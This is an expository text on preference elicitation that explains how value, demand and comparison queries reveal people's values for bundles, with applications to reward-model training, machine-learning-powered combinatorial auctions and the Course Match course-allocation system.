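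Values with interactions among at most k items are also easy to learn if k is small, as Blum and colleagues report from later work. If only pairs interact, the program can again ask about every item and every pair, and calculate each correction by subtraction. But small mistakes in the answers can add up. The predicted value of a bundle S is

v(S) = sum of the values of all pairs in S − (|S| − 2) × sum of the values of single items in S

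where |S| is the number of items in S. For ten items, each single value counts eight times. If someone overstates each item's separate value by $1 but values the pairs correctly, the prediction for all ten is $80 too low.

The program doesn't have to know in advance which structure applies. Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, prove that if two classes of value functions are each easy to learn, so is their union. One way to learn the union is to run both learning methods and compare the results. If they disagree about a bundle, asking the person to value that bundle rules out at least one of them. The person's values must still belong entirely to one of the two classes, so the proof doesn't cover every mixture of them.

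### Testing a guess with a demand query

Values can be hard to learn even when they have a short description. Blum and colleagues recount an example by Dana Angluin with 40 shoes in 20 pairs. Any bundle that contains a complete pair is worth 1, and so is one other bundle, made up of one shoe from each pair. An XOR bid with 21 entries describes these values completely, but finding the bundle with no complete pair takes more than 500,000 value queries on average.

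Angluin's field, computational learning theory, studies how programs can learn functions by asking questions about them. Researchers in that field use the term "membership query" for what auction researchers call a value query. A program can also make an equivalence query, in which it presents a complete guess at the function and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, a bundle for which the guess is wrong.

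*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) shows that value queries and equivalence queries together make XOR bids easy to learn. The program first guesses that every bundle is worth 0. When it receives a counterexample, it tries removing each item in turn and leaves out those whose removal doesn't change the value. The remaining items and their value form one entry of the bid, which the program adds to its guess. For a bid with t entries over m items, this takes t + 1 equivalence queries and at most tm value queries. For the shoes, this means 22 equivalence queries and at most 840 value queries.

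Nobody could easily check a guess about a million bundles. Lahaie and Parkes therefore replace equivalence queries with demand queries when the aim is to divide items among several people:

1. Run a learning algorithm for each person until it needs to test its guess.
2. Calculate the best allocation according to the current guesses, with supporting prices.
3. Show each person their bundle and the prices, and ask whether they would prefer another bundle.
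4. If nobody would, stop. Otherwise, ask the person who objects for the values of the offered bundle and the preferred one.

At least one of these two values must differ from the guess, because if both matched, the preferred bundle could not be better than the offered one at prices that support the guess. This difference is the counterexample the learning algorithm needs to continue. If nobody objects, the allocation is efficient even if the guesses are wrong about many other bundles.

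A similar question works for one person. The program can set each bundle's price to its guessed value and ask whether any bundle is worth more than its price. The guesses for XOR bids are never too high, so if a guess is wrong, that bundle is worth more than its price.

These demand queries put prices on bundles because prices on single items would not be enough. In the grid example, an XOR bid with only 21 entries describes each person's values, yet the problem remains exponentially hard for demand queries with item prices. Bundle prices can take a long time to state, however. Blumrosen and Nisan point out that an XOR bid needs a separate entry for every bundle even to express a price of 1 per item.

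The number of queries Lahaie and Parkes's method needs depends on the number of items and the length of each person's value description. This is compatible with Nisan and Segal's theorem, because in the worst case the description contains 2^m − 1 numbers for m items. The description's length also depends on the language used to write it. If five positive or negative prices on sets of items describe someone's values for 30 items, the method needs at most 152 demand queries to test guesses and 3,020 value queries to learn the prices, plus up to two value queries for each objection.

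*A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie, 2007) developed this into a system that can use a different learning algorithm for each person. At the time, leading auctions that asked questions over several rounds and guaranteed efficiency all used the XOR language. In Lahaie's experiments, other languages needed fewer queries where XOR was a poor fit.

Goldberg and colleagues show that a full description of a buyer's demand can be hard to learn even when the goods are substitutes. They study the bidding language of the Product-Mix Auction, which the Bank of England has used since 2011. With each bid, a buyer states a price for each good and gets whichever good is the best bargain. If such bids alone can describe the buyer's demand, the number of demand queries needed to learn it grows linearly with the number of bids. Some demands also require negative bids, which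 cancel part of the others. The number of queries can then grow as the number of bids raised to the power of the number of goods, although efficient allocations remain easy to find.

### How much simulated bidders had to reveal

Worst cases may be a poor guide to typical ones. Hudson and Sandholm (2002) tested this in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, using randomly generated values that included both complements and substitutes. Their program kept an upper and a lower limit on the value of every bundle to every bidder. Each answer also tightened the limits on other bundles, because a bundle is worth at least as much as any smaller bundle inside it.

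The program asked about bundles at random, but skipped any that could no longer be part of the best allocation. With two bidders and ten items, it needed an average of 361 value queries out of a possible 2,046. That is about a third of the number needed to learn one bidder's value for every bundle. The share of possible queries it needed fell as the number of items grew. Without the skipping rule, asking at random used almost all the possible queries, so most of the reduction came from the rule.

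Asking about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations looked more sensible but did worse. It took either every possible question or about half of them, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

Hudson and Sandholm also tried easier questions. When they alternated value queries with comparison queries, and counted a comparison as a tenth of a value query, the average total fell from 361 to 324. In another version, bidders gave rough upper and lower limits and refined them only when necessary. With two bidders and eight items, this took an average of 230 units, where finding every value exactly would have taken 1,020. Adding comparisons reduced the average to 172.

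The simulated bidders always answered accurately and never tired, and their values did not come from real people. Even so, 361 questions comes to about 180 per bidder for only ten items. Nisan and Segal noted in 2006 that no simulation had yet handled more than about a dozen items.

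## Learning from comparisons between bundles

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons, so people don't have to put a number on anything. But each comparison shows only which of two options is better. Balcan and colleagues worked out how much a program can learn about the values of bundles from comparisons alone.

In their set-up, the program receives bundles at random from a source it doesn't control, much as raters see whatever responses a language model writes. The program can ask for a comparison between any two bundles it has received, and must then predict comparisons between new bundles from the same source.

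### Learning up to a factor

The definition excuses mistakes about bundles of similar value. A class of value functions is comparator-learnable with separation α if a program can, with high probability, find a prediction rule such that, for random bundles S and T,

P(T is worth at least α times as much as S, but the rule favours S) ≤ ε

With α = 1, every mistake counts, while with α = 2, a mistake counts only if the better bundle is worth at least twice as much as the other. The number of sampled bundles may grow only polynomially with the number of items n and with 1/ε.

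The method relies on an additive score that roughly follows the true values. Suppose g is such a score, possibly raised to some power, and v(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ α × v(S) for every bundle S. If T is worth more than α times as much as S, then

g(S) ≤ α × v(S) < v(T) ≤ g(T)

So g ranks the two bundles correctly. Raising an additive score to a positive power doesn't change its ranking, so the additive score ranks them correctly too.

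The program can't simply fit this score to the pairs that differ by a factor of α, because comparisons don't show which pairs those are. Balcan and colleagues solve this with landmarks:

1. Take a random sample of bundles as landmarks and sort them by value, using comparisons.
2. Take a much larger sample and use comparisons to find where each bundle falls among the landmarks.
3. For every pair of landmarks, look for an additive score and a threshold that separate the sampled bundles worth less than the lower landmark from those worth more than the higher one. Ignore the bundles in between.
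4. Keep the landmark pairs for which this works, but drop any pair whose range contains the range of another successful pair.
5. To compare two new bundles, look for a remaining score that puts one below its threshold and the other above it. Predict that the second is worth more.

If two landmarks differ by more than a factor of α, step 3 must succeed, because the score g would work. Step 4 is necessary because a score gives no reliable information about bundles between its two landmarks. With enough landmarks, most pairs of new bundles that differ by a factor of α have two suitable landmarks between them.

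The sample sizes in the proof are far from practical. For 20 items, 10% error and 90% confidence, the formulas give 92 landmarks and, ignoring a constant factor, about 19 million other bundles, even though 20 items can form only about a million different bundles. The theory therefore helps show how difficulty grows with the number of items and what kinds of values are easier to learn, but it isn't useful for planning how much data to collect.

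### How different two bundles have to be

Here are the separations that Balcan and colleagues prove are achievable, with constant factors ignored in the last three rows:

| Values | Separation for n items | For 20 items | Sample grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | n |
| Interactions among at most k items | 1 | 1 | n^k |
| Coverage | 1 + ε | 1.1 if ε is 0.1 | n³ |
| Submodular with curvature κ | 1/(1 − κ), or √n if lower | 1.25 if κ is 0.2 | n |
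| Submodular | √n | 4.5 | n |
| XOS | √n | 4.5 | n |
| Subadditive | √n × log n | 13 | n |

In the coverage row, each item covers certain topics, for example, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the topics it covers.

The second row is the only one in the table that allows complements. It covers the k-additive functions described earlier. These are exactly additive once each small set has its own weight, so the program needs no separation. For 20 items, n^k is 400 if only pairs interact and 8,000 if triples do. These figures describe how the number of sampled bundles grows, and placing each bundle among the landmarks takes several comparisons. Balcan and colleagues describe a stamp collector who wants complete sets. If no set has more than k stamps, the collector's values belong to this class.

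For submodular values, they also prove that no method can achieve a separation that grows more slowly than about the cube root of n, divided by log n. The proof uses functions in which each bundle in a huge family can be worth a lot or a little, regardless of what the others are worth, so comparisons between sampled bundles give no information about the rest. For 20 items, the cube root is 2.7 and the logarithm is 3.0, so this limit rules nothing out. The best possible growth rate lies between the cube root and the square root, and finding it was still an open problem in 2016. For XOS values, the square root is nearly the best possible.

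Asking people to put a number on each bundle, instead of comparing bundles, might not help. Balcan and colleagues knew of no method that did better than √n for submodular functions, even when given the exact value of every sampled bundle. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (2026) reports that such negative results led researchers to study narrower classes of functions.

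The separation matters most when a rater chooses between two good answers. Suppose the answers are worth 10 and 8, and their value is a submodular function of 20 criteria. The rater may easily see which is better, but there is no guarantee that a program could predict that choice, because the values differ by a factor of only 1.25 and the required separation is 4.5. The guarantee applies to telling a good answer from a very poor one. As training improves a model, more of the comparisons that matter are between answers of similar quality.

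The guarantee can also be empty, because it limits only the share of all random pairs that differ by the required factor and are predicted wrongly. If only 5% of pairs differ by that much and ε is 5%, a rule that mispredicts all of those pairs still satisfies the definition.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

A program can predict people's choices well without learning the values behind them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat prediction and learning the values as separate goals in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, which covers values that are a weighted sum of known features. If people answer without error, predicting their choices is easy, and the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

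Recovering the weights from comparisons may be impossible. Suppose that in every pair people see, one answer is both more accurate and clearer than the other. They will choose that answer whether they care mostly about accuracy or mostly about clarity. Any positive weights then predict every choice correctly, so more data of this kind doesn't narrow them down. The weights start to matter when an optimiser has to give up some clarity for accuracy.

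Errors in people's choices can help recover the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how often people choose one answer over another shows how much higher its score is, which gives an equation for the weights. Ge and colleagues build on an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues that such comparisons are enough to recover the weights if the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways. For example, if accuracy and clarity always rise by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The result also requires people's errors to follow the assumed formula.

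Choosing the comparisons removes the problem in the error-free case. Suppose accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w. The program first compares an answer that is ahead in accuracy with one that is equally far ahead in clarity. If the person picks the more accurate one, w is above 0.5. It next sets a lead of 0.1 in accuracy against a lead of 0.3 in clarity. If the person still picks accuracy, then

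0.1 × w > 0.3 × (1 − w)

and w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range. With 20 features, roughly 170 comparisons are enough to get within a distance of 0.01 of the true weights.

When people make errors, the method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It needs more repetitions as the options get closer in value. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and values lie between 0 and 1, people would choose the better option in the finest comparisons only about 50.06% of the time, so a reliable majority would take millions of answers.

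The method also assumes the program can construct an option with any mix of features. Bundles are less flexible, since an item is either present or absent. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, give an example with four items that a person has ranked individually. Item values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first and last items together are worth more than the middle two under the first set of values (6 against 5), but less under the second (6 against 7).

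Their method abstains unless all the simplest models that fit the person's answers make the same prediction. These models can include interactions, but only those needed to fit the answers. In another of their examples, four items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a penalty of 10 if the first three appear together. Five numbers describe these values, whereas a model with every interaction among up to three items has 14.

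Chosen questions can also measure marginal values directly. Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, study how an organisation can pick a small set of AI systems when only the best output on each task matters. The systems are then substitutes. When outputs are simply right or wrong, a new system's marginal value is

share of tasks the current set fails × share of those tasks the new system solves

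If the current set of systems fails on 20% of tasks and a new system solves half of those, adding it raises the share of tasks solved by 10 percentage points. The program therefore tests new systems only on tasks that the current set fails. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee still holds, apart from a small error.

With comparisons, a natural goal is to choose a set that beats every system outside it as often as possible, but this objective is not submodular, so the usual guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply. Neoh and colleagues instead use a weighted measure of success against the outside systems, which is submodular, and then convert the result into a guarantee about the original goal.

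### Weights that depend on which bundles people saw

When an additive model cannot represent people's values, its fitted weights depend on which bundles are in the data. Suppose an explanation can include a diagram, a worked example and a warning about a common mistake. The diagram and the worked example make the same point, so including one or both adds 2 to the explanation's value. The warning always adds 1.

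People compare explanations that differ in a single item, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If there is no diagram, they prefer the version with the worked example 88% of the time. If there is one, they are indifferent and choose it 50% of the time. An additive model has to use a single weight w for the worked example in both cases. If a share q of these comparisons have no diagram, the best fit satisfies

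1 / (1 + exp(−w)) = 0.88 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q)

This gives the following weights, even with unlimited data:

| Comparisons without a diagram | Weight of the worked example | Weight of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

People's values are the same in every row, but the worked example counts for more than the warning in the first two rows and less in the others.

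In the first and last rows, the model fits the data perfectly and goes wrong only when the policy's explanations differ from those in the data. If people saw only explanations without a diagram and the policy then learns to include one, the model still gives the worked example 2 points. With room for one more item, the policy adds the worked example, which is now worth nothing, instead of the warning. The policy makes the opposite mistake if everyone saw diagrams and developers later use the reward model for a text-only product. An extra weight of −2 when the diagram and the worked example appear together would correct both mistakes, but estimating it requires comparisons both with and without a diagram.

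Survey researchers define an attribute's effect in terms of the other attributes that appear with it. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as job candidates, whose attributes vary at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines an attribute's average effect as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when that attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes shown, so the effect can change if the mix of profiles does.

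The same thing happens with any reward model that is too simple for the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest fit to people's choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weighting doesn't affect the ideal fit if the model can represent the true probabilities, but otherwise it determines which errors the model makes.

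The errors can reverse a preference. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model can only score them a, −a and 0, for some number a. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit for a is about 1, which wrongly ranks the first response above the second. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit is about −0.4, which correctly ranks the second response highest.

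Experiments on real data also show that the choice of comparisons matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's answers as the correct ones. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time and the others 74% to 78%. The datasets differ in subject as well as in how items combine, so these results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from interactions.

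Pukdee and colleagues explain the differences by two properties of the data, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference in score between two responses, and larger margins make the order easier to learn. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Models trained on the two safety datasets were the least accurate, because these datasets had low connectivity to UltraFeedback's general requests, despite fairly large margins. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies this analysis to pairs whose preferred response is the best of several samples, and identifies ways of forming such pairs that preserve the true ranking.

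### More flexible models

A neural network can represent interactions that an additive model misses, but without further assumptions it may need far more data. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the value lost by choosing the response with the highest learned reward. For N comparisons and d input features, the main term of their bound shrinks in proportion to

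N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

Here β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people more often have a clear favourite.

With 20 features, β = 1 and α close to 1, halving this term takes about 4 million times as many comparisons. If the reward is much smoother, with β = 20, it takes only eight times as many, or 512 times as many if α is close to 0. These figures come from an upper limit on the loss, and real networks may learn much faster. But the guarantee improves quickly only if the reward has some regular structure.

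The solver that searches for the best combination also has to be able to handle the learned function. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives this as the reason methods for learning preferences over combinations still rely on weighted sums. Programs can learn non-linear functions, but solvers often don't support them.

Submodular functions are a useful compromise, because the greedy algorithm can optimise them well. Bhatt, Das and Bilmes (2024), in *Deep Submodular Peripteral Networks*, designed a neural network that is submodular whatever its weights are. It works in three stages:

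1. A network turns each item into a list of non-negative features.
2. For each feature, the model combines the items' values, for example by adding them or taking the highest.
3. Further layers combine the results into one number, using only non-negative weights and functions that rise ever more slowly.

The traveller's books show how this produces diminishing returns. Suppose the guidebooks score 10 and 9.5 for information about the city, and the phrasebook scores 6 for help with the language. If the model adds up each feature but caps city information at 10, the two guidebooks together are worth 10, and the better guidebook and the phrasebook together are worth 16. The same design rules out complements, so no choice of weights could make the camera body and lens worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

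The network learns from graded comparisons, which state how much better one set is than another. If the true difference is Δ and the model's difference is δ, the basic loss is

|Δ| × log(1 + exp(1 − δ/Δ))

When the true difference Δ is 2, the loss is 4.3 if the model predicts the reverse (δ = −2), 2.6 if it predicts no difference (δ = 0) and 1.4 if it is exactly right (δ = 2). The loss keeps falling if the model overestimates the difference in the right direction, so it doesn't force δ to match Δ. An additional term pushes δ towards zero when Δ is almost zero.

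Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on choosing varied sets of images. The graded answers came from a formula that measures how well a set represents a collection, not from people. On one dataset with 100 kinds of image, they used the learned function to choose 100 images. This set scored 92% as high on the original formula as a set chosen with the formula itself. A set chosen with a standard set network, which lacks the submodular constraint, scored 56%.

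The choice of comparisons mattered here too. Some training pairs compared a varied group of images with a group of similar ones. Others included sets, found by optimisation, that the network currently rated highest or lowest, and the formula graded these comparisons. Without these sets, the result fell from 92% to 83%, and a simple classifier trained on the chosen images was right 48% of the time instead of 68%. Including them corrects the model where an optimiser is most likely to exploit its errors. The formula's answers were always exact, but people's judgments of how much better one set is would be noisier.

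## Adaptive questioning with a learned model of the person

Bhatt and colleagues' network did better when its training pairs included the sets it currently rated highest. Auction researchers use a similar idea to decide what to ask bidders. Their programs keep a model of each bidder's values and use it to choose questions about the bundles that are likely to matter.

### Asking about the predicted best

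Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2021), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, describe MLCA, an auction that asks only value queries. It repeats a simple loop:

1. Ask every bidder to value a few random bundles.
2. Fit a model to each bidder's answers and use it to predict that bidder's value for every bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
4. Ask each bidder what their bundle in that allocation is really worth to them.
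5. Add the answers to the data and return to step 2, until the questions run out.

If a bidder has already valued the bundle in step 4, the program looks for the best allocation that gives them a bundle they haven't valued yet. The final allocation uses only values that bidders have stated, so a wrong prediction can waste a question, but nobody receives a bundle based on a predicted value.

The loop corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. Suppose a bidder values A at 1 and A with B at 10. Linear regression predicts 9 for B alone. If B is worth nothing without A, the program may soon propose B alone, and the bidder's answer would correct the estimate. If another bidder says that a camera body and a lens are each worth nothing alone, an additive model predicts a value of zero for the pair. The program then has no reason to ask about the pair, even if the bidder values the two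 together.

A later auction, BOCA, reduces this problem. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) explains that BOCA estimates a plausible upper limit on the value of each bundle, then looks for the allocation with the highest total of these limits. A bidder can then be asked about a bundle because the model is unsure of its value, even if the predicted value is low.

A solver also has to be able to optimise the model, because step 3 runs hundreds of times in one auction. Brero and colleagues compared four models. Two very flexible ones predicted values slightly better than a quadratic model, which allows interactions between pairs of items. But the quadratic model led to the best allocations because the solver could find its optimum reasonably quickly.

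Their largest test simulated a spectrum auction with 98 licences and ten bidders. They measured efficiency, the total value of the final allocation as a share of the highest possible total. With 500 value queries per bidder, MLCA reached 96.4%. The combinatorial clock auction, a format that ten countries used between 2012 and 2014, reached 94.2%. In it, bidders first answer demand queries at rising prices, then state values for bundles they choose.

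MLCA's results depended on how well the model fit the bidders' values. In a simulated auction where the quadratic model could represent those values exactly, MLCA and the clock auction both reached 100%, and MLCA needed only 100 queries. In another, where values were much less regular, the clock auction did slightly better.

### Networks in which extra items never lower the value

Later auctions replaced the quadratic model with a neural network designed for bundles, the monotone-value neural network. Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, set out how it works. Each item is an input, 1 if the bundle contains it and 0 if not. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function

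φ(z) = min(t, max(0, z))

Each unit's output is 0 when its input z is negative, rises with z, and stops rising at the cap t. All weights must be zero or positive, and all biases zero or negative. Adding an item then never lowers any unit's output, so it never lowers the bundle's value. An empty bundle gives every unit an input of zero or less, so its value is 0.

Three hidden units with a cap of 1 are enough for the traveller's values from earlier sections:

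v = 100 × φ(body + lens − 1) + 10 × φ(first guidebook + 0.95 × second guidebook) + 6 × φ(phrasebook)

The camera body alone gives φ(0) = 0, while the body and lens together give φ(1) = 1 and a value of 100. The negative bias makes the body and lens complements. The guidebooks are worth 10 and 9.5 separately, but together they exceed the cap and are worth only 10, so the cap makes them substitutes.

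Weissteiner and colleagues introduced these networks in 2022 and proved that they can represent any value function in which extra items never lower the value. They cannot represent the two headache drugs that cancel each other out, because adding the second drug lowers the value. In return, they learn better than ordinary networks from few answers, and a standard solver can find the best bundle.

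When many bidders have similar values, training a separate network for each bidder wastes questions on learning the same things repeatedly. Maruo and Kashima train all the networks together and add a penalty for differences between some of their weights. In simulations, this raised efficiency when there were many bidders and few questions, for example with 196 items and more than 30 bidders.

### Prices first, values later

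The random questions at the start of MLCA and BOCA are a weakness. A company that wants licences in one region may struggle to value a random selection from the whole country, and we learn little from its answer about the bundles it would consider buying. A demand query produces a useful bundle straight away, because the bidder chooses it.

Soumalias and colleagues therefore built an auction, MLHCA, that starts with demand queries and moves on to value queries. To learn from a demand query, the network predicts which bundle the bidder will choose at the given prices. Suppose it predicts a surplus of 12 for one bundle, but the bidder chooses another for which it predicts 9. The loss is the difference, 3, and training changes the network to reduce it.

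To compare the two kinds of question, Soumalias and colleagues trained networks on 60 answers from a simulated bidder. They measured the average error on random bundles and on bundles that the bidder would choose at some set of prices:

| Training questions | Error on random bundles | Error on bundles the bidder would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 60 value queries | 0.052 | 0.236 |
| 60 demand queries | 0.103 | 0.128 |
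| 40 demand and 20 value queries | 0.037 | 0.044 |

The network trained on random value queries was more than four times worse on the bundles that matter for the allocation. Here too, a model's errors depend on which bundles are in its data. Demand queries cover these bundles but mainly reveal differences in value, so the network trained on those queries often misjudged the overall level of value.

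Demand queries can also miss the best allocation. Suppose two bidders compete for 20 identical licences. Each values eleven or more at 110, exactly ten at 99, and fewer than ten at nothing. Identical licences have the same price, so each bidder prefers eleven to ten at any price below 10 and wants none above it. Neither ever asks for ten, although giving ten to each is worth 198. If the auctioneer considers only bundles that bidders have asked for, one bidder gets eleven and the total is 110, or 56% of the best. A value query about ten licences would reveal the better allocation. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, in some auctions, no set of demand queries can achieve much more than 50% of the best total, even if bidders also state the exact value of every bundle they chose.

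Switching from one kind of question to the other can make the allocation worse. If a bidder chooses a bundle at a price of $50, the auctioneer knows only that it is worth at least $50. If it is actually worth $100 and a value query then reveals that a competing bundle is worth $70, the auctioneer would switch to the worse bundle. MLHCA avoids this by using the first value query to ask each bidder for the exact value of the bundle they would receive if the auction ended then. Without this question, efficiency in the most realistic simulation fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch and took 20 more value queries to recover.

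In the main experiments, each auction could ask every bidder up to 100 questions. MLHCA used 40 demand queries and 60 value queries. These are the losses in efficiency, in percentage points:

| Simulated auction | MLHCA (both kinds) | BOCA (value queries) | ML-CCA (demand queries) | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
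| Many regions | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

ML-CCA, the best earlier method based on demand queries, also trains a network for each bidder. The often-quoted tenfold reduction in loss comes from the first row, where BOCA was already within half a point of the best possible result. The 58% reduction in queries comes from cases such as the single-region auction, where MLHCA needed 42 queries to beat BOCA's result from 100.

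The simulation with many regions imitates Canada's 2014 spectrum auction and is the most realistic. In it, MLHCA's loss was 38% lower than BOCA's and 31% lower than ML-CCA's. MLHCA overtook BOCA after 54 questions and ML-CCA after 74. An improvement of two percentage points would be worth over $100 million in an auction of that size.

However, the simulated bidders answered every question perfectly, whereas real bidders find demand queries difficult. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people considered only a few bundles they had picked before the auction. The resulting losses of 4% to 11% were larger than most of the differences between these methods.

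### When the best guess is not the best question

Most questions in these auctions are about whatever currently looks best. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) prove that this approach can take far more questions than necessary. They study prices that "clear" the market, meaning bidders' demands at those prices can all be met at once.

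In the smallest example, two bidders compete for one item. Their values for it are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. A price clears the market if exactly one bidder wants the item. The price most likely to work is just above 5, but if it fails, nobody wants the item and both other cases remain possible. Starting with this price, the program needs 1.85 rounds on average.

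Starting with a price between 3 and 4 works only 35% of the time. If it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, which identifies the case and leads to a price that works. This approach takes 1.65 rounds on average. The difference grows with the number of cases. Paul Tosta and colleagues construct an example that can have any number of cases. With 1,000, the greedy program needs 334 rounds on average, while a better one needs at most ten.

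A network trained by reinforcement learning to choose prices that account for later rounds found the better opening price in the small example. In three of the four sets of larger simulated auctions, however, an earlier method that looks only one step ahead needed fewer questions than the network, although the network chose its prices hundreds of times faster.

### Course Match

Universities face a similar problem when they divide limited course seats among students, who care about their whole schedules. At Wharton and Columbia Business School, students using a system called Course Match give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can give any pair an adjustment from −200 to 200. A schedule's value is the sum of these numbers for its courses and pairs, so this bidding language can express interactions only between two courses at a time.

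Course Match gives every student a nearly equal budget of artificial money. It searches for prices at which the demand for courses roughly matches the number of seats, and gives each student the affordable schedule with the highest value according to their form.

Before Wharton adopted the system, the economists Budish and Kessler tested it in a laboratory experiment with 25 courses, which form 300 pairs. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that students gave values to only half the courses on average and made an average of 1.08 adjustments, with a median of zero.

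Budish and Kessler also asked students to compare the schedule they received with several others. About 16% of the answers contradicted the student's form, with a median difference in value of 13%. Soumalias and colleagues also describe this result as about 16% of students preferring another schedule, but their own simulations use a share of comparisons. Despite these mistakes, 42% of students preferred their Course Match schedule to the one from Wharton's previous system, and 32% preferred the old one. Budish and Kessler concluded that students reported their preferences accurately enough to benefit.

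### Correcting the form with comparisons

Soumalias and colleagues designed an extension, MLCM, that keeps the form and adds optional comparison queries. MLCM first trains a monotone-value network on the student's completed form. It then has the student compare schedules they could afford at approximate prices, and updates the network after each answer with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Their worked example has four courses and a simple additive model. The student can take two courses, but can't afford courses 1 and 2 together:

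| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Predicted best schedule | True value of that schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Student's form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

According to the form, the best schedule is courses 2 and 4, and the second best is courses 1 and 4. The student says that courses 1 and 4 are better, which raises the model's value for course 1 and lowers its value for course 2. The next comparison, of courses 1 and 3 with courses 1 and 4, corrects the order of courses 3 and 4. The program now picks the best schedule, although three of its four course values are still wrong.

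With more schedules, the program keeps a list sorted by the student's answers. It takes the unlisted schedule with the highest predicted value and finds its place by asking the student to compare it with the middle schedule on the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After 25 answers, the list contains at least ten schedules, and their order gives the student's preference between any two of them.

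Soumalias and colleagues tested MLCM on 100 simulated students choosing up to five of 25 courses. They tuned the students' mistakes to match Budish and Kessler's results. Here is how much students valued their schedules in one typical setting, as a percentage of the average when the system knows everyone's true values:

| Information about each student | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
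| Form with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Form and 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Form and 10 chosen comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Form and 20 chosen comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Complete true values | 100.0 | 73.1 |

Across all the settings tested, ten comparisons raised the average result by 7% to 11% and the worst-off student's result by 17% to 29%. Random comparisons barely helped, because most involve schedules the student would never choose.

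These students made no mistakes in their comparisons. People usually find it easier to compare two schedules than to put numbers on courses, but they don't always answer correctly. Later work by some of the same researchers reports that MLCM loses half its benefit if 16% of answers are wrong.

### Few interactions or few reports?

A median of zero adjustments could mean that students' values for courses are close to additive, or that students don't take the trouble to report interactions between courses.

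The missing values for single courses suggest that effort matters, since entering them doesn't require thinking about interactions. But a student who will take five courses has little reason to enter a value for the least attractive of 25, so many of these gaps may be harmless.

Most of the benefit from comparisons seems to come from correcting the values of single courses, so we cannot answer the question from the improvement alone either. In the simulation above, where courses interact and students forget about half of their adjustments, ten comparisons raised the average by 10.5%. Soumalias and colleagues also simulated students whose true values were additive, and tuned their mistakes to produce the same rate of contradictory answers as in the laboratory. For these students, ten comparisons raised the average by 9.0%.

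The result for a form without mistakes, 98.8%, depends on the interactions that the researchers built into the simulated students. Real students might have stronger preferences about combinations of three or more courses, so adjustments for pairs might capture less of what they care about.

Counting adjustments also misses some of the strongest interactions. Course Match considers only permissible schedules, so students don't need to report timetable clashes or missing prerequisites. For example, two courses at the same hour are nearly perfect substitutes, but no adjustment for them appears on the form.

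Some researchers do not ask about interactions at all. To avoid overloading students, *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) asked them only about individual courses. It collected 700 usable responses, but these cannot show whether the students' values were additive.

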